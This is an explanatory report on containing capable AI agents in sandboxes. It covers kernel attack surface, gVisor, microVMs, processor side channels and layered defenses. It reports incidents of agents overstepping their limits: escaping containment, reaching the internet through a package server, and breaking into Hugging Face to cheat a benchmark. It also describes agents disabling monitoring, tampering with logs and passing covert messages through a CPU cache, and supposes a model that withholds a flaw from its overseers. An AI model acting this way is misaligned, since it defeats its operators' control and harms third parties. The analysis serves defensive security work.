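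Researchers found PwnEscape with a model's help, so AI can contribute more than the Trail of Bits agent's failure suggests. People directed the PwnEscape work, whereas the agent worked mostly alone. An operator shouldn't rely much on this difference, because the agent lacked judgment about where to look, and newer models are likely to have more of it.

In October 2026, OpenAI described strengthening the systems in which it trains and evaluates its models, and then attacking them with its strongest models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) likewise describes agents that exploited software vulnerabilities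 and reached restricted networks.

These escapes are more worrying than the ones from the engineer's development machine, because OpenAI had prepared the virtual machines for this kind of attack. If these machines were the microVMs that OpenAI had required since July, the failed Firecracker run would also be less reassuring. But OpenAI's agents had explicit permission to attack and far more computing power than an ordinary coding agent. The company was looking for weaknesses to fix before it resumed training.

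There is less evidence about AI attacks on gVisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026), which proposes stronger isolation, cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and from virtual machines. For gVisor, it cites earlier research on vulnerabilities in the network stack, not an escape by an agent. This doesn't show that gVisor is safer than a microVM, since researchers may have spent less effort attacking gVisor.

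Most of these tests also leave out an active defender, and it's unclear how much one would help. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. A fair test would put the monitor outside the sandbox, let it stop the agent, and record how often the agent escapes before the monitor reacts. For a microVM, the result would depend heavily on whether the monitor treats a crashed guest or host as an attack, since both the benchmark's strongest model and the Trail of Bits agent caused crashes before they escaped.

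## Which ways out does a smaller kernel interface leave open?

Seccomp, gVisor and microVMs protect the host's kernel, but a model can escape its sandbox without attacking a kernel. It may misuse a network service it is allowed to contact, use an access key that someone left where it can read it, or read data that leaks through shared hardware. A package server that answers the model's requests is also attack surface, but counts of system calls or lines of kernel code don't include it.

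### A package service with a route to the internet

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym with agents in containers that had no direct internet connection. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them request packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could connect to the internet to download packages, so any flaw that let an agent choose what Artifactory contacted would give the agent internet access too.

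Agents had already found such a flaw in May, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they had also begun leaving each other notes in Artifactory, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. An internal team saw some of this in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on June 27 led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory the same way, and the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.

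In early July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. It revoked their credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the evaluations on July 7. By July 8 agents had regained internet access through a different flaw.

The agents were looking for ExploitGym's answers. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, along with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers, become root on at least one server and download four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

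Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. It closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, a week after the agents' last known activity at Hugging Face.

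A perfect kernel boundary would probably not have prevented the break-in. Two agents did escape their sandboxes on July 9 and become root in the surrounding virtual machines, but other agents had already reached the internet in May and on July 8. When the second of the two tried to connect from its virtual machine, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, and it got out through Artifactory instead.

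Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident was an ordinary design failure. OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but gave them all access to one shared component with a network connection. He is right about the design, but the agents' skill mattered too, because they found new flaws in a commercial product soon after OpenAI blocked the old ones. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight CVEs, though OpenAI may have found some of them through its own searches.

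Hard tasks also led the agents to look for ways out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production instructions and agent software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. AI control can't rely on this reduction, because a model working against its operator may ignore instructions.

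### Network controls outside the sandbox

A model with root inside a virtual machine can switch off a firewall that runs there. A firewall on the host works until the model takes over the host. One on a separate machine can keep working even then, as OpenAI's outbound controls did when they blocked the agent on July 9.

Even a separate firewall fails if the model can obtain the credentials used to configure it. Later in July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI now isolates high-risk workloads at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster and has added controls meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary.

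The safest kind of rule is an allow-list, which permits only the listed destinations and blocks all others. Crosley reports in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* that an allow-list kept the agents out of Hugging Face's production database. But agents can still reach unlisted destinations if a permitted service can contact them on the agents' behalf, as Artifactory could.

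A package service is much safer if it holds a fixed, read-only collection and has no internet connection of its own. Agents then have no connection to redirect and nowhere to leave notes. But they can't install a package that nobody thought to include, so operators will be tempted to make exceptions.

On July 20 OpenAI cut off the agents' access to Artifactory and initially blocked all outbound connections from these workloads. On September 20 an internal model still escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model had been given an ordinary search task and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot, as 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) reports.

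Monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes the upgrades OpenAI made after July as insufficient.

OpenAI then removed the connection instead of filtering it. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that frontier models would lose internet access during training. They now practice browsing in an offline imitation of the web. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI said in November that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that it can halt a research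 model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it is measured from when the order is given. If detection took 15 minutes again, a model would still have most of that time to send data out. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's experience since July showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

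### Folders, control interfaces and keys

Some sandboxes fail because the operator gave the model access to something it should not have. No software flaw is involved, so patching doesn't help.

Shared folders are a common way out. Developers often let an agent write directly to a project folder on the host so that they can see its work. If a program on the host later runs a file from that folder, the model's code runs on the host. A microVM doesn't prevent this, because the operator chose to share the folder. It is safer to give the agent a copy and review its changes before they reach the original.

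Control interfaces are more dangerous. Container software accepts commands to start new containers and set their privileges, so a model that can send these commands can often give itself access to the host. OpenAI's o1 used a misconfigured interface of this kind in 2024. An agent that needs to start containers should do so inside its own virtual machine, using container software that controls nothing else.

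Stored keys let a model act as someone else. Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, and agents later used a flaw to turn it into administrator access. On July 19, a different internal model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. An operator cleaning up after an escape should therefore replace every key the model could have read, including any it might have copied elsewhere.

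An agent can also use access tokens that other people have exposed. OpenAI reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The institute thinks this may have happened because the agents had open internet access and no explicit instructions on how they could use it. An operator can't prevent strangers from publishing their tokens, but an agent without internet access can't find or use them.

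When the agent does need a key, a program outside the sandbox can add it to approved requests, as Vercel's firewall does. The model can still use whatever rights the key carries, so a key that only allows reading one repository is much safer than one that allows changing all of them.

Operators should fix these problems before they strengthen isolation. Suppose a deployment has a 10 percent chance of containing a usable set-up mistake and, independently, a 5 percent chance of containing a usable kernel flaw. The total risk is 14.5 percent. Making the kernel flaw ten times less likely through isolation lowers the total to about 10.5 percent, while making the mistake ten times less likely through checks lowers it to about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but the larger risk is always the better target if both take the same effort to reduce, and checking a configuration is usually less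 work than changing the sandbox.

Set-up mistakes are also easy to exploit, as the first SandboxEscapeBench results showed. A model that uses a valid key doesn't crash anything, so a monitor has less to notice than it would with a kernel exploit.

Stronger isolation does make some mistakes harmless, such as excessive privileges, which in a microVM apply only to the guest.

Later changes may open gaps in a set-up that was correct at first. OpenAI's technical report notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It recommends that organizations use their own AI agents to keep testing whether the most important restrictions still hold.

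### What the processor leaks

Programs on the same processor affect each other's speed. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and it guesses which instructions a program will need next. A program can time its own operations and sometimes infer from them what another program has been doing, or even recover that program's data. This is called a side channel, and it usually lets an attacker read data but not write it.

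In a 2023 study that HackerNoon later republished, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues tested Firecracker against known microarchitectural attacks. They found that it offered little protection itself and depended on defenses in the processor and the host kernel. One attack worked against Firecracker's virtual machines but not against ordinary processes, and the defenses Amazon recommended did not stop it. Another worked even with the recommended defenses in place and each core limited to one thread.

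VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, showed that a guest could read the memory of its own virtual machine monitor, in this case QEMU in its default configuration. The flaw affected all of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5 and some older Intel ones. On a Zen 4 processor, the attack leaked about 32 bytes per second. At that rate, reading a gigabyte would take about a year, but reading a typical encryption key would take only a second once the attacker had located it in memory. The monitor should therefore hold as few secrets as possible, especially if an agent will run for months.

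Agents can also use shared hardware to communicate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate microVMs exchanged messages through the processor's cache, without a network or shared files. This is easier than stealing data because both sides cooperate. 机器之心 adds that in most of these tests the researchers specified the channel or supplied the encoding, and that most channels were slow. In one other test, the agents started from a fairly broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves.

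The experiment matters for AI control because many safety measures rely on copies of a model being unable to coordinate. For instance, an untrusted model that reviews another copy's work is less useful if the two can agree on a signal, and even a slow channel can carry a signal of a few bits.

Some of the defenses slow a server much more than others. Linux's fix for VMScape clears the processor's predictions before control returns from the guest to the monitor. The researchers measured a slowdown of about 1 percent in common workloads, and a much larger one for guests that rely heavily on emulated devices. Firecracker's developers recommend that production hosts turn off simultaneous multithreading, which runs two threads on each core, but a busy server may then lose a fifth of its capacity or more, depending on the work. Core scheduling, a Linux feature, often reduces capacity less because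 it keeps both threads running but lets only programs that trust each other share a core.

Even with these measures, guests on different cores may still affect each other, because cores usually share a larger cache. Only separate physical machines prevent this, and many operators would find one machine per agent too expensive. They could still keep the agent off any machine that holds the monitor or valuable keys, which costs far less.

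For now, side channels seem a less likely way out than software flaws. The Trail of Bits agent found them too unreliable even with the host's protections off. PwnEscape could leak as much in one packet as VMScape leaked in one second. But side channels don't depend on a mistake in the sandbox's software, so a company that removed every such mistake would still be exposed to them.

### What a graphics processor adds

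Agents that train or run AI models often need a graphics processor. Its driver is large and runs inside the kernel, and programs control it mainly through *ioctl*, the system call whose commands are hard to filter with seccomp. In an ordinary container, the model's code sends these commands straight to the host's driver.

gVisor can't answer them itself, because only the real driver can operate the card. For Nvidia's cards, the Sentry recognizes a limited set of commands and passes them on to the host. This is partly a return to Janus's approach of checking requests and passing them on. The checks do remove some of the driver's interface, but gVisor's documentation tells users that driver updates must be part of any security plan, with or without gVisor.

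A virtual machine can take over an entire card. The guest kernel then runs the driver, so a flaw in the driver gives the model control of only the guest. A hardware unit on the host limits which memory the card can access. The remaining surface includes the card's own firmware and the host code that hands the card over. The host also has to reset the card properly between guests, or the next guest could inherit anything the model left on it.

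Sharing one card among several virtual machines is cheaper but less secure, because the host must run management software from the card's maker. Nvidia's security bulletins have repeatedly listed flaws in that software.

| Public since | Flaw | Component at fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969) | Graphics processors from AMD, Apple and others | One program could read data another had left behind |
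| September 2024 | CVE-2024-0132 | Nvidia's Container Toolkit | Container escape; the first fix was incomplete |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23266 | Nvidia's Container Toolkit | Container escape |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23280 | Nvidia's Linux driver | Memory corruption in the kernel |

The two container escapes came from flaws in a tool that prepares containers to use the card. Like runc and Firecracker's jailer, it runs on the host with high privileges. In LeftoverLocals, Trail of Bits showed that one program could reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model from data left in the card's memory. This did not affect Nvidia's cards.

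Most coding work needs no graphics processor. An agent that needs one only occasionally could submit jobs to a separate machine that has a graphics processor but no keys or other users' data. A malicious job could still take over that machine, but the model would gain less from doing so.

### Where removing things helps

Attack surface reduction works well against network and graphics flaws if the operator removes the whole connection or device. A sandbox without a network card can't contact a package service or a stranger's website, and one without a graphics processor doesn't need the driver or the tool that sets it up. Filtering commands or destinations helps less, because the operator has to anticipate how the model might use the ones that are still allowed. OpenAI's filters failed in July and September, and the company removed internet access in October.

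Reducing the attack surface also helps with set-up mistakes. A key that isn't on the machine can't leak from it, and an operator can check a short list of folders and permissions more reliably than a long one. But the operator still has to get the remaining settings right, and a smaller kernel interface doesn't help with that.

A smaller kernel interface protects least against processor side channels, because any model that can run code can use the processor. The operator can limit what shares the processor with the model, mainly by moving secrets and other workloads to different machines. That requires more hardware, whereas removing an unneeded network card or graphics processor usually costs nothing.

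## Does less reachable code mean fewer escapes, and do layers multiply?

Removing a device from a sandbox removes every flaw in the code that serves it. Most attack surface reduction is less complete, and its supporters report the gain as a percentage. That percentage is useful only if it roughly matches the drop in the number of flaws a model could use. Whether it does depends on what the percentage measures.

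### What each measure counts

The simplest measure of attack surface is the number of system calls the sandbox can make to the host kernel, which an operator can read directly from the filter. But calls can expose very different amounts of kernel code, from a few hundred lines to every driver on the machine. The number also changes as the software grows. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) found 55 permitted calls in Firecracker's default filter and 84 in gVisor's. In 2020 the counts were 36 for Firecracker and at most 68 for gVisor, although part of gVisor's increase may come from different settings.

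Reachable code is a finer measure, which *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) defines exactly, using a call graph, a map of which kernel functions can call which others. Some functions are entry points, which the attacker can call directly. Others are barriers, which stop anyone without the right privileges. The attack surface is every function that a chain of calls can reach from an entry point without passing through a barrier, so its size depends on the attacker as well as the software. In Ubuntu's 2012 server kernel, it was about 6.1 million lines for an attacker who could reach everything and 2.4 million for an ordinary program without special privileges.

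As a third measure, Kurmus and colleagues counted the reachable functions that developers had once changed to fix a recorded vulnerability (CVE). They then compared all these measures on a smaller kernel, which they built by recording the kernel code a web server used and including only the features that code needed. The table shows the attack surface for an ordinary program.

| Measure | Ubuntu's kernel | Smaller kernel | Reduction |
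|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable functions | 92,244 | 15,575 | 83% |
| Reachable lines of code | 2,403,022 | 425,361 | 82% |
| Reachable functions with a past CVE | 485 | 203 | 58% |

The functions that remained were about 3.5 times as likely to have a past CVE as the removed ones. Either the code that servers need has more flaws, or people have searched it harder. Kurmus and colleagues favor the second explanation. They cite earlier studies that found more bugs in drivers, where much of the code is rarely used, than elsewhere in the kernel. One of their examples is a flaw in a rarely used type of network socket that gave local users root access in 2010. The smaller kernel they built for a workstation didn't contain the code for that socket type.

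If they are right, past CVEs understate how much removing code helps against a model, because a model can search neglected code as easily as popular code. The 82 percent figure would then be closer to the truth than the 58 percent figure. But nobody has tested this by having a model search both kernels.

Line counts are also an imperfect measure because they don't distinguish safety checks from other code. The fix for PwnEscape, for example, added a check in five places, which made the kernel slightly larger.

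Different measures can even reverse a ranking. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on the same machine. The monitor of arrakis, a microVM product, used 5 to 8 different host calls in their tests, the fewest of the five, while gVisor used 33 to 41. They also checked whether sandboxed code could reach 14 kernel features, each linked to a family of past vulnerabilities. The code could reach 5 of these features in gVisor, the fewest, and 12 in arrakis, the most and one more than in an ordinary container.

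The second ranking is probably unfair to microVMs, because most of those features would lead to the guest's kernel in a microVM but to the host's kernel in a container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine their measures into a single score. They also note that a small surface limits which code an attacker can reach, but not how many bugs that code has.

### Why gVisor runs as much host code as a container

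The usual ranking puts microVMs first, gVisor second and containers last, but line counts by Anjali and colleagues complicate it. The researchers ran each workload for ten minutes and excluded lines that ran just as often on an idle machine. The table breaks their totals down by workload, and each figure is a sum of the overlaps they published.

| Workload | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
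| Processor | 72,000 | 78,000 | 50,000 |
| Network | 76,000 | 81,000 | 57,000 |
| Memory | 72,000 | 77,000 | 53,000 |
| Writing files | 72,000 | 79,000 | 63,000 |

gVisor used the most host code every time, even though the host accepts far fewer kinds of call from it than from a container. The reason is that both need similar services from the host. gVisor has its own network stack, for instance, but the host still has to check and route its packets. In the network test, gVisor ran about 19,000 lines of the host's networking code and the container about 20,400.

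Line counts don't measure how often the code ran or who chose its inputs, and these differed much more. In the memory test, the container called the host's main memory-mapping function over a million times. gVisor called it 5,382 times, because the Sentry requests memory in large blocks and divides them up itself.

For Firecracker, the measurement may instead undercount the reachable code. Firecracker ran about 12,400 lines of host networking code in the network test, but a hostile guest could trigger more by sending unusual packets. PwnEscape was a flaw in the host's networking code.

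Anjali and colleagues describe their results as only a hint about security. Recording normal use misses part of the attack surface, while a call graph usually includes paths that no real input can follow. That helps explain why Kurmus and colleagues, using a call graph, counted 2.4 million reachable lines for an ordinary program and Anjali and colleagues recorded about 91,000 for a container, although their kernels also differed. The true surface is probably somewhere in that wide range.

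A more direct measure is to run exploits that work on the full kernel against the reduced one, as OpenAI did in the kernelCTF environment. Two percent still worked, which suggests a larger benefit than any of the line counts do, though an attacker might have adapted some of the exploits that failed.

### From flaws to a probability

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any real sandbox. Suppose usable flaws appear in the code a model can reach at a rate of *r* per year, and each stays open for *w* years. On average, *rw* flaws are open at once. If flaws arrive independently, the chance that none is open is e^(−*rw*), so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−*rw*).

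With 12 new flaws a year and 30 days to fix each, about one flaw is open on average, and the chance that at least one is open at any given time is 63 percent. Cutting the rate of new flaws by 90 percent lowers that chance to 9.4 percent, and a 99 percent cut lowers it to about 1 percent.

The estimate depends on how we measure the reduction. If the kernel built by Kurmus and colleagues cut the rate of usable flaws by the same proportion as it cut reachable code, the chance would fall from 63 to 16 percent, but only to 34 percent if the rate fell by the same proportion as past CVEs.

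These figures are for a single moment, but an agent may work for months. Over a deployment of length *T*, the agent could use any flaw that appears during the deployment or in the time *w* before it starts, so the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − e^(−*r*(*w* + *T*)). The third column of the table gives this chance for a one-year deployment.

So far, *w* has been the time from a flaw's publication to its repair, which is right for an attacker who relies on published flaws. For a model that can find unknown flaws, *w* is the flaw's whole lifetime. The last column uses five years, close to the average age of the serious flaws that Alsawaf's screening picked out in July 2026.

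| Usable flaws per year | Open at a given moment (30 days each) | Open at some time in a year (30 days each) | Open at a given moment (5 years each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 9.4% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 1.0% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.012 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.8% |

A 90 percent cut gives a good result in the second column but almost no benefit in the last. Even a 99.9 percent cut leaves about a 6 percent chance that an unknown flaw is open. Faster patching doesn't lower that chance, because nobody can patch a flaw before someone finds it.

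The calculation assumes that flaws arrive independently, but they often come in groups, like the four related flaws in Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends*. If the 12 flaws a year arrived four at a time, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment would fall from 63 to 22 percent. However, the operator would then have to fix four flaws at once, and missing any of them would leave the sandbox open.

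### An open flaw is not yet a found one

Under these assumptions, the percentages are upper bounds on the chance of escape, because the model still has to find a flaw and exploit it. If it has a chance *f* of doing both for each open flaw, independently, the chance of escape is 1 − e^(−*rwf*). In the 99.8 percent case, six flaws are open on average, so the model would escape about 6 percent of the time if *f* is 1 percent and 45 percent of the time if *f* is 10 percent.

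A tenfold increase in the model's skill therefore cancels a tenfold cut in flaws. OpenAI's agents found 5.7 times as many exploitable kernel flaws in October 2026 as in July. If *f* rose by the same factor, the net effect of a tenfold cut in flaws would be less than that of a twofold cut with *f* unchanged. OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October, so skill explains only part of the rise, but a model's operator may spend as much on tokens.

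Shrinking the surface can also raise *f* by giving the model less code to search. Suppose 60 open flaws are spread evenly through the code, and a model has enough tokens to examine a tenth of it. The model comes across about six flaws. Removing 90 percent of the code leaves six flaws, but the model can now examine all the remaining code, so it still comes across about six and the reduction has achieved nothing.

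The example shows a weakness in all three measures, although real searches are more complicated because flaws are spread unevenly and a model will start with the most promising code. A model needs only one flaw, and the time it takes to find the first depends on the number of flaws per line, not the number of lines. Reduction starts to help when so little code remains that the model can search all of it and may find nothing. Until then, an operator gains more from code with fewer flaws per line, such as code written in a memory-safe language or already searched with a strong model.

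### When layers multiply

If an attacker needs a flaw in each of two layers, and the layers fail independently, the chance that both are open is the product of their individual chances. Two layers that each have a 9.4 percent chance of being open are both open 0.9 percent of the time. That is about as good as a 99 percent cut in flaws behind a single layer, and often much easier to achieve.

gVisor gives an example of layers that were largely independent in its account of a real Linux networking flaw. The exploit used the machine's internal network interface, and in gVisor that interface exists only inside the sandbox. If the Sentry had contained a similar mistake, Go's checks would probably have prevented the damage, and an attacker who got past those would still have faced the filter around the Sentry.

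The failure rates of two protections don't multiply if the protections guard different routes. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) describes such a pair. OpenShift sandboxed containers contain kernel exploits but don't filter network traffic, while Nvidia's OpenShell catches attempts to send data out but can't stop a kernel exploit. Together they cover more threats, but only one layer protects against each threat. If each product has a 9.4 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 18 percent. An operator should still use both, because removing either one leaves a route unprotected. Vercel likewise says that isolation holds only if both the microVM and the host's network controls hold.

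Layers also have to be switched on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked six standard Linux restrictions, such as seccomp and AppArmor, on each of the five products. Of the 30 combinations, only 8 were active by default. Operators could add another 16 by changing how they deploy the products, and the other 6 would require source code changes.

### When one flaw defeats both

If there is also a 2 percent chance of a single flaw that defeats both layers, the total rises from 0.9 to 2.9 percent, most of it from the shared flaw. Making each layer about ten times stronger then lowers the total only to 2.0 percent. Further work on either layer will barely reduce it until the operator deals with what they share.

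PwnEscape was a flaw of this kind. The host kernel enforces both Firecracker's virtual machine boundary and the restrictions around its monitor, so an attacker who could run code in that kernel did not have to break either layer first.

Spreading agents across several cloud suppliers would not have helped much either. The Hacker News notes that almost every large cloud uses the same layer of the Linux kernel to separate its customers, so an operator using several clouds might well have had the same flaw in each.

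To find shared weaknesses, an operator can ask what enforces each layer. The table applies this to some common pairs.

| Layers | What they share |
|---|---|
| A container's namespaces and its seccomp filter | The host kernel |
| gVisor's Sentry and the filter around it | The host kernel, for the few flaws that code can trigger without a system call |
| A microVM and a firewall on the same host | The host kernel |
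| A microVM and a firewall on a separate machine | Any credentials on the host that can change the firewall |

A kernel flaw can disable one layer and leave another working, even if both depend on the same kernel. In Rickerd's test of Copy Fail, for instance, the kernel's other checks continued to work because the flaw let him change cached files but not run code in the kernel. The 2 percent in the example should therefore include only flaws that can disable both layers.

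The attacker's skill is a shared factor too. Suppose an operator thinks a model is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 19 percent chance of breaking each layer. The average chance per layer is still about 9.4 percent, but the chance of breaking both is 1.8 percent instead of 0.9, because a model that breaks one layer isn't the harmless kind and so has a 19 percent chance of breaking the other. An operator who tested the layers separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the chance of breaking both.

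Layers also protect less over time. The 0.9 percent figure assumes that an escape requires both layers to be open at the same moment. A model that has broken the first layer may be able to stay there unnoticed until a flaw appears in the second. With 1.2 flaws a year in each layer, each has a 73 percent chance of being open at some time during the year, so the chance that both will have been open is about 53 percent. The risk of escape is somewhat lower, because the first layer has to open before the second closes. An operator can reduce it much further by regularly replacing the sandbox, including the monitor or Sentry process, with a clean copy, which forces the model to start again from the first layer.

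## What isolation do security bodies and engineers recommend for such models?

Official guidance ranks sandboxes by strength and leaves operators to decide how much risk of escape they will accept. Engineers who have seen models escape tend to give more definite recommendations. These differ mainly in how capable an attacker they assume, and in whether they aim to prevent an escape or to reduce what the attacker gains from one.

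### A virtual machine with a container inside

Britain's NCSC advised against relying on containers alone well before models could break out of them. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its 2022 and 2024 guidance, the NCSC considers the separation provided by a shared kernel generally too weak to serve as a strong boundary by itself. It therefore treats a hypervisor as the minimum and recommends running a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and privileges the program doesn't need. The SandboxEscapeBench paper likewise advises developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default.

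NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends virtualization, to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. NVIDIA is concerned with a more ordinary threat, an outsider who hides instructions in a code repository, rather than a model that works against its operator. Coding agents often run commands with all the permissions of the person using them, so an agent that follows the hidden instructions can use those permissions against that person.

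The inner container is the weaker of the two barriers, but it can keep the model from having root in the guest. Some hypervisor attacks, including Januscape, need root there, so the model would have to exploit the guest kernel before using them. This is a modest obstacle for a model that finds kernel flaws easily, and it disappears if the operator gives the model root so that it can install packages.

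The evidence supports the NCSC's warning about containers better than it supports confidence in hypervisors. SandboxEscapeBench didn't test hypervisors, and researchers published several escapes from KVM in 2026. This doesn't contradict the NCSC, which called a hypervisor a minimum, but an operator who stops at the minimum is relying on advice from a time when few attackers could find a hypervisor flaw.

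The NCSC issued interim advice on August 20, 2026, and is preparing formal guidance to replace it. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that agents should now always run in a sandbox with several layers of isolation. The NCSC also provides a scale for compute isolation, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware, and a four-level scale for network access, from no restrictions to no external connection and a locally hosted model. An operator must choose a point on each scale based on how much autonomy the agent needs and how much damage would be tolerable.

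In May, six agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It suggests that organizations first consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since using a simpler tool or dropping the task may carry less risk.

### Treating the agent as an advanced persistent threat

Artem Dinaburg, who ran the virtual machine test for Trail of Bits, concludes that an ordinary virtual machine will no longer contain a sufficiently capable agent. He argues that for a sandbox to be useful, people must be able to see what the agent is doing, move files in and out, and usually give the agent some network access. Each of these needs software that the guest and host share, and a capable agent can search that software for flaws.

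Dinaburg recommends treating such an agent as an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled, well-funded intruder who keeps working at one target, often for a government. Defenders against such intruders assume some barriers will fail, so he wants operators to give the agent few privileges, log and monitor what it does, limit how long it runs, and start each job in a clean environment.

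Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted Dinaburg's conclusion and introduced it with "It won't work." That summary claims more than Dinaburg's test supports. Dinaburg rejects an off-the-shelf virtual machine, but his first suggestion for something better is Firecracker, which also runs virtual machines. He and the NCSC therefore disagree less than a reader of the headlines might think. Both want a hypervisor, and Dinaburg specifies a small one with fast updates.

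### How strong an intruder?

The term "well-funded intruder" covers a wide range of attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, divides attackers more finely. It defines five security levels for AI developers, each named for the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate budget for one operation |
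|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND designed the levels to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Some of its recommendations, such as guarding buildings and vetting staff, have little to do with a model in a sandbox. A model also starts out able to run code, unlike the outside attackers RAND considered.

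The budgets still help place a model on the scale, though a dollar spent on tokens buys more than a dollar spent on people. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, slightly above the SL3 limit. At contest prices of at least $20,000 each, exploits for the 948 flaws it found would have cost about $19 million, above the SL4 limit. The comparison is rough, since contest prices would fall if researchers offered hundreds of exploits at once, and these exploits did not have to escape a sandbox. Even so, an operator who gives a cyber-capable model a large token budget should probably plan for an SL4 attacker, at least in software.

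Reaching SL5 takes a long time. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could do it without help from national security agencies.

### Smaller interfaces and faster repair

A model needs a flaw to get through a hypervisor, because persuasion won't work. Engineers can remove flaws and the features that contain them. On this view, the Trail of Bits result is a reason to improve virtual machines.

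Paolo Bonzini, who helps maintain QEMU, has defended part of this view. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, he responded to one of the agent's findings by saying that the feature was needed only for Windows XP and Windows 2003 and should be retired, and he linked to a patch. The agent's last escape combined four flaws, including one in that feature. Removing the feature beforehand would have broken that chain on a machine that ran only Linux, though the agent might have found another flaw to use instead.

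Evidence also supports fast patching, since an up-to-date kernel would have blocked the attacks that crashed the Firecracker host. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that the company mobilized more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas, had AI agents write all the patches, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Engineers had to undo only 0.53 percent of the fixes. However, follow-up checks found that some fixes had entered the source code without reaching every running machine. The same gap had left an OpenAI host open to a published kernel flaw in July.

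OpenAI argues that defenders have a head start because they can use the strongest models before attackers obtain anything comparable. That advantage holds against outsiders with open-weight models, but not if the attacker is the newest model itself. The developer can search the sandbox for flaws with an older model, which may miss some that the new one would find, or with the new model. If the new model is working against its operator, it could report most flaws and withhold one. Engineers can check that a reported flaw is real, but they have no comparable check for unreported ones.

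Operators need to both cut features and repair flaws, but the case for cutting features is stronger because it also removes flaws that nobody has reported.

### Dedicated machines

An operator can also give each agent its own physical machine. An agent that escapes its virtual machine then reaches a computer with no other customers, no monitoring software and no useful passwords. Dedicated hardware also removes most processor side channels.

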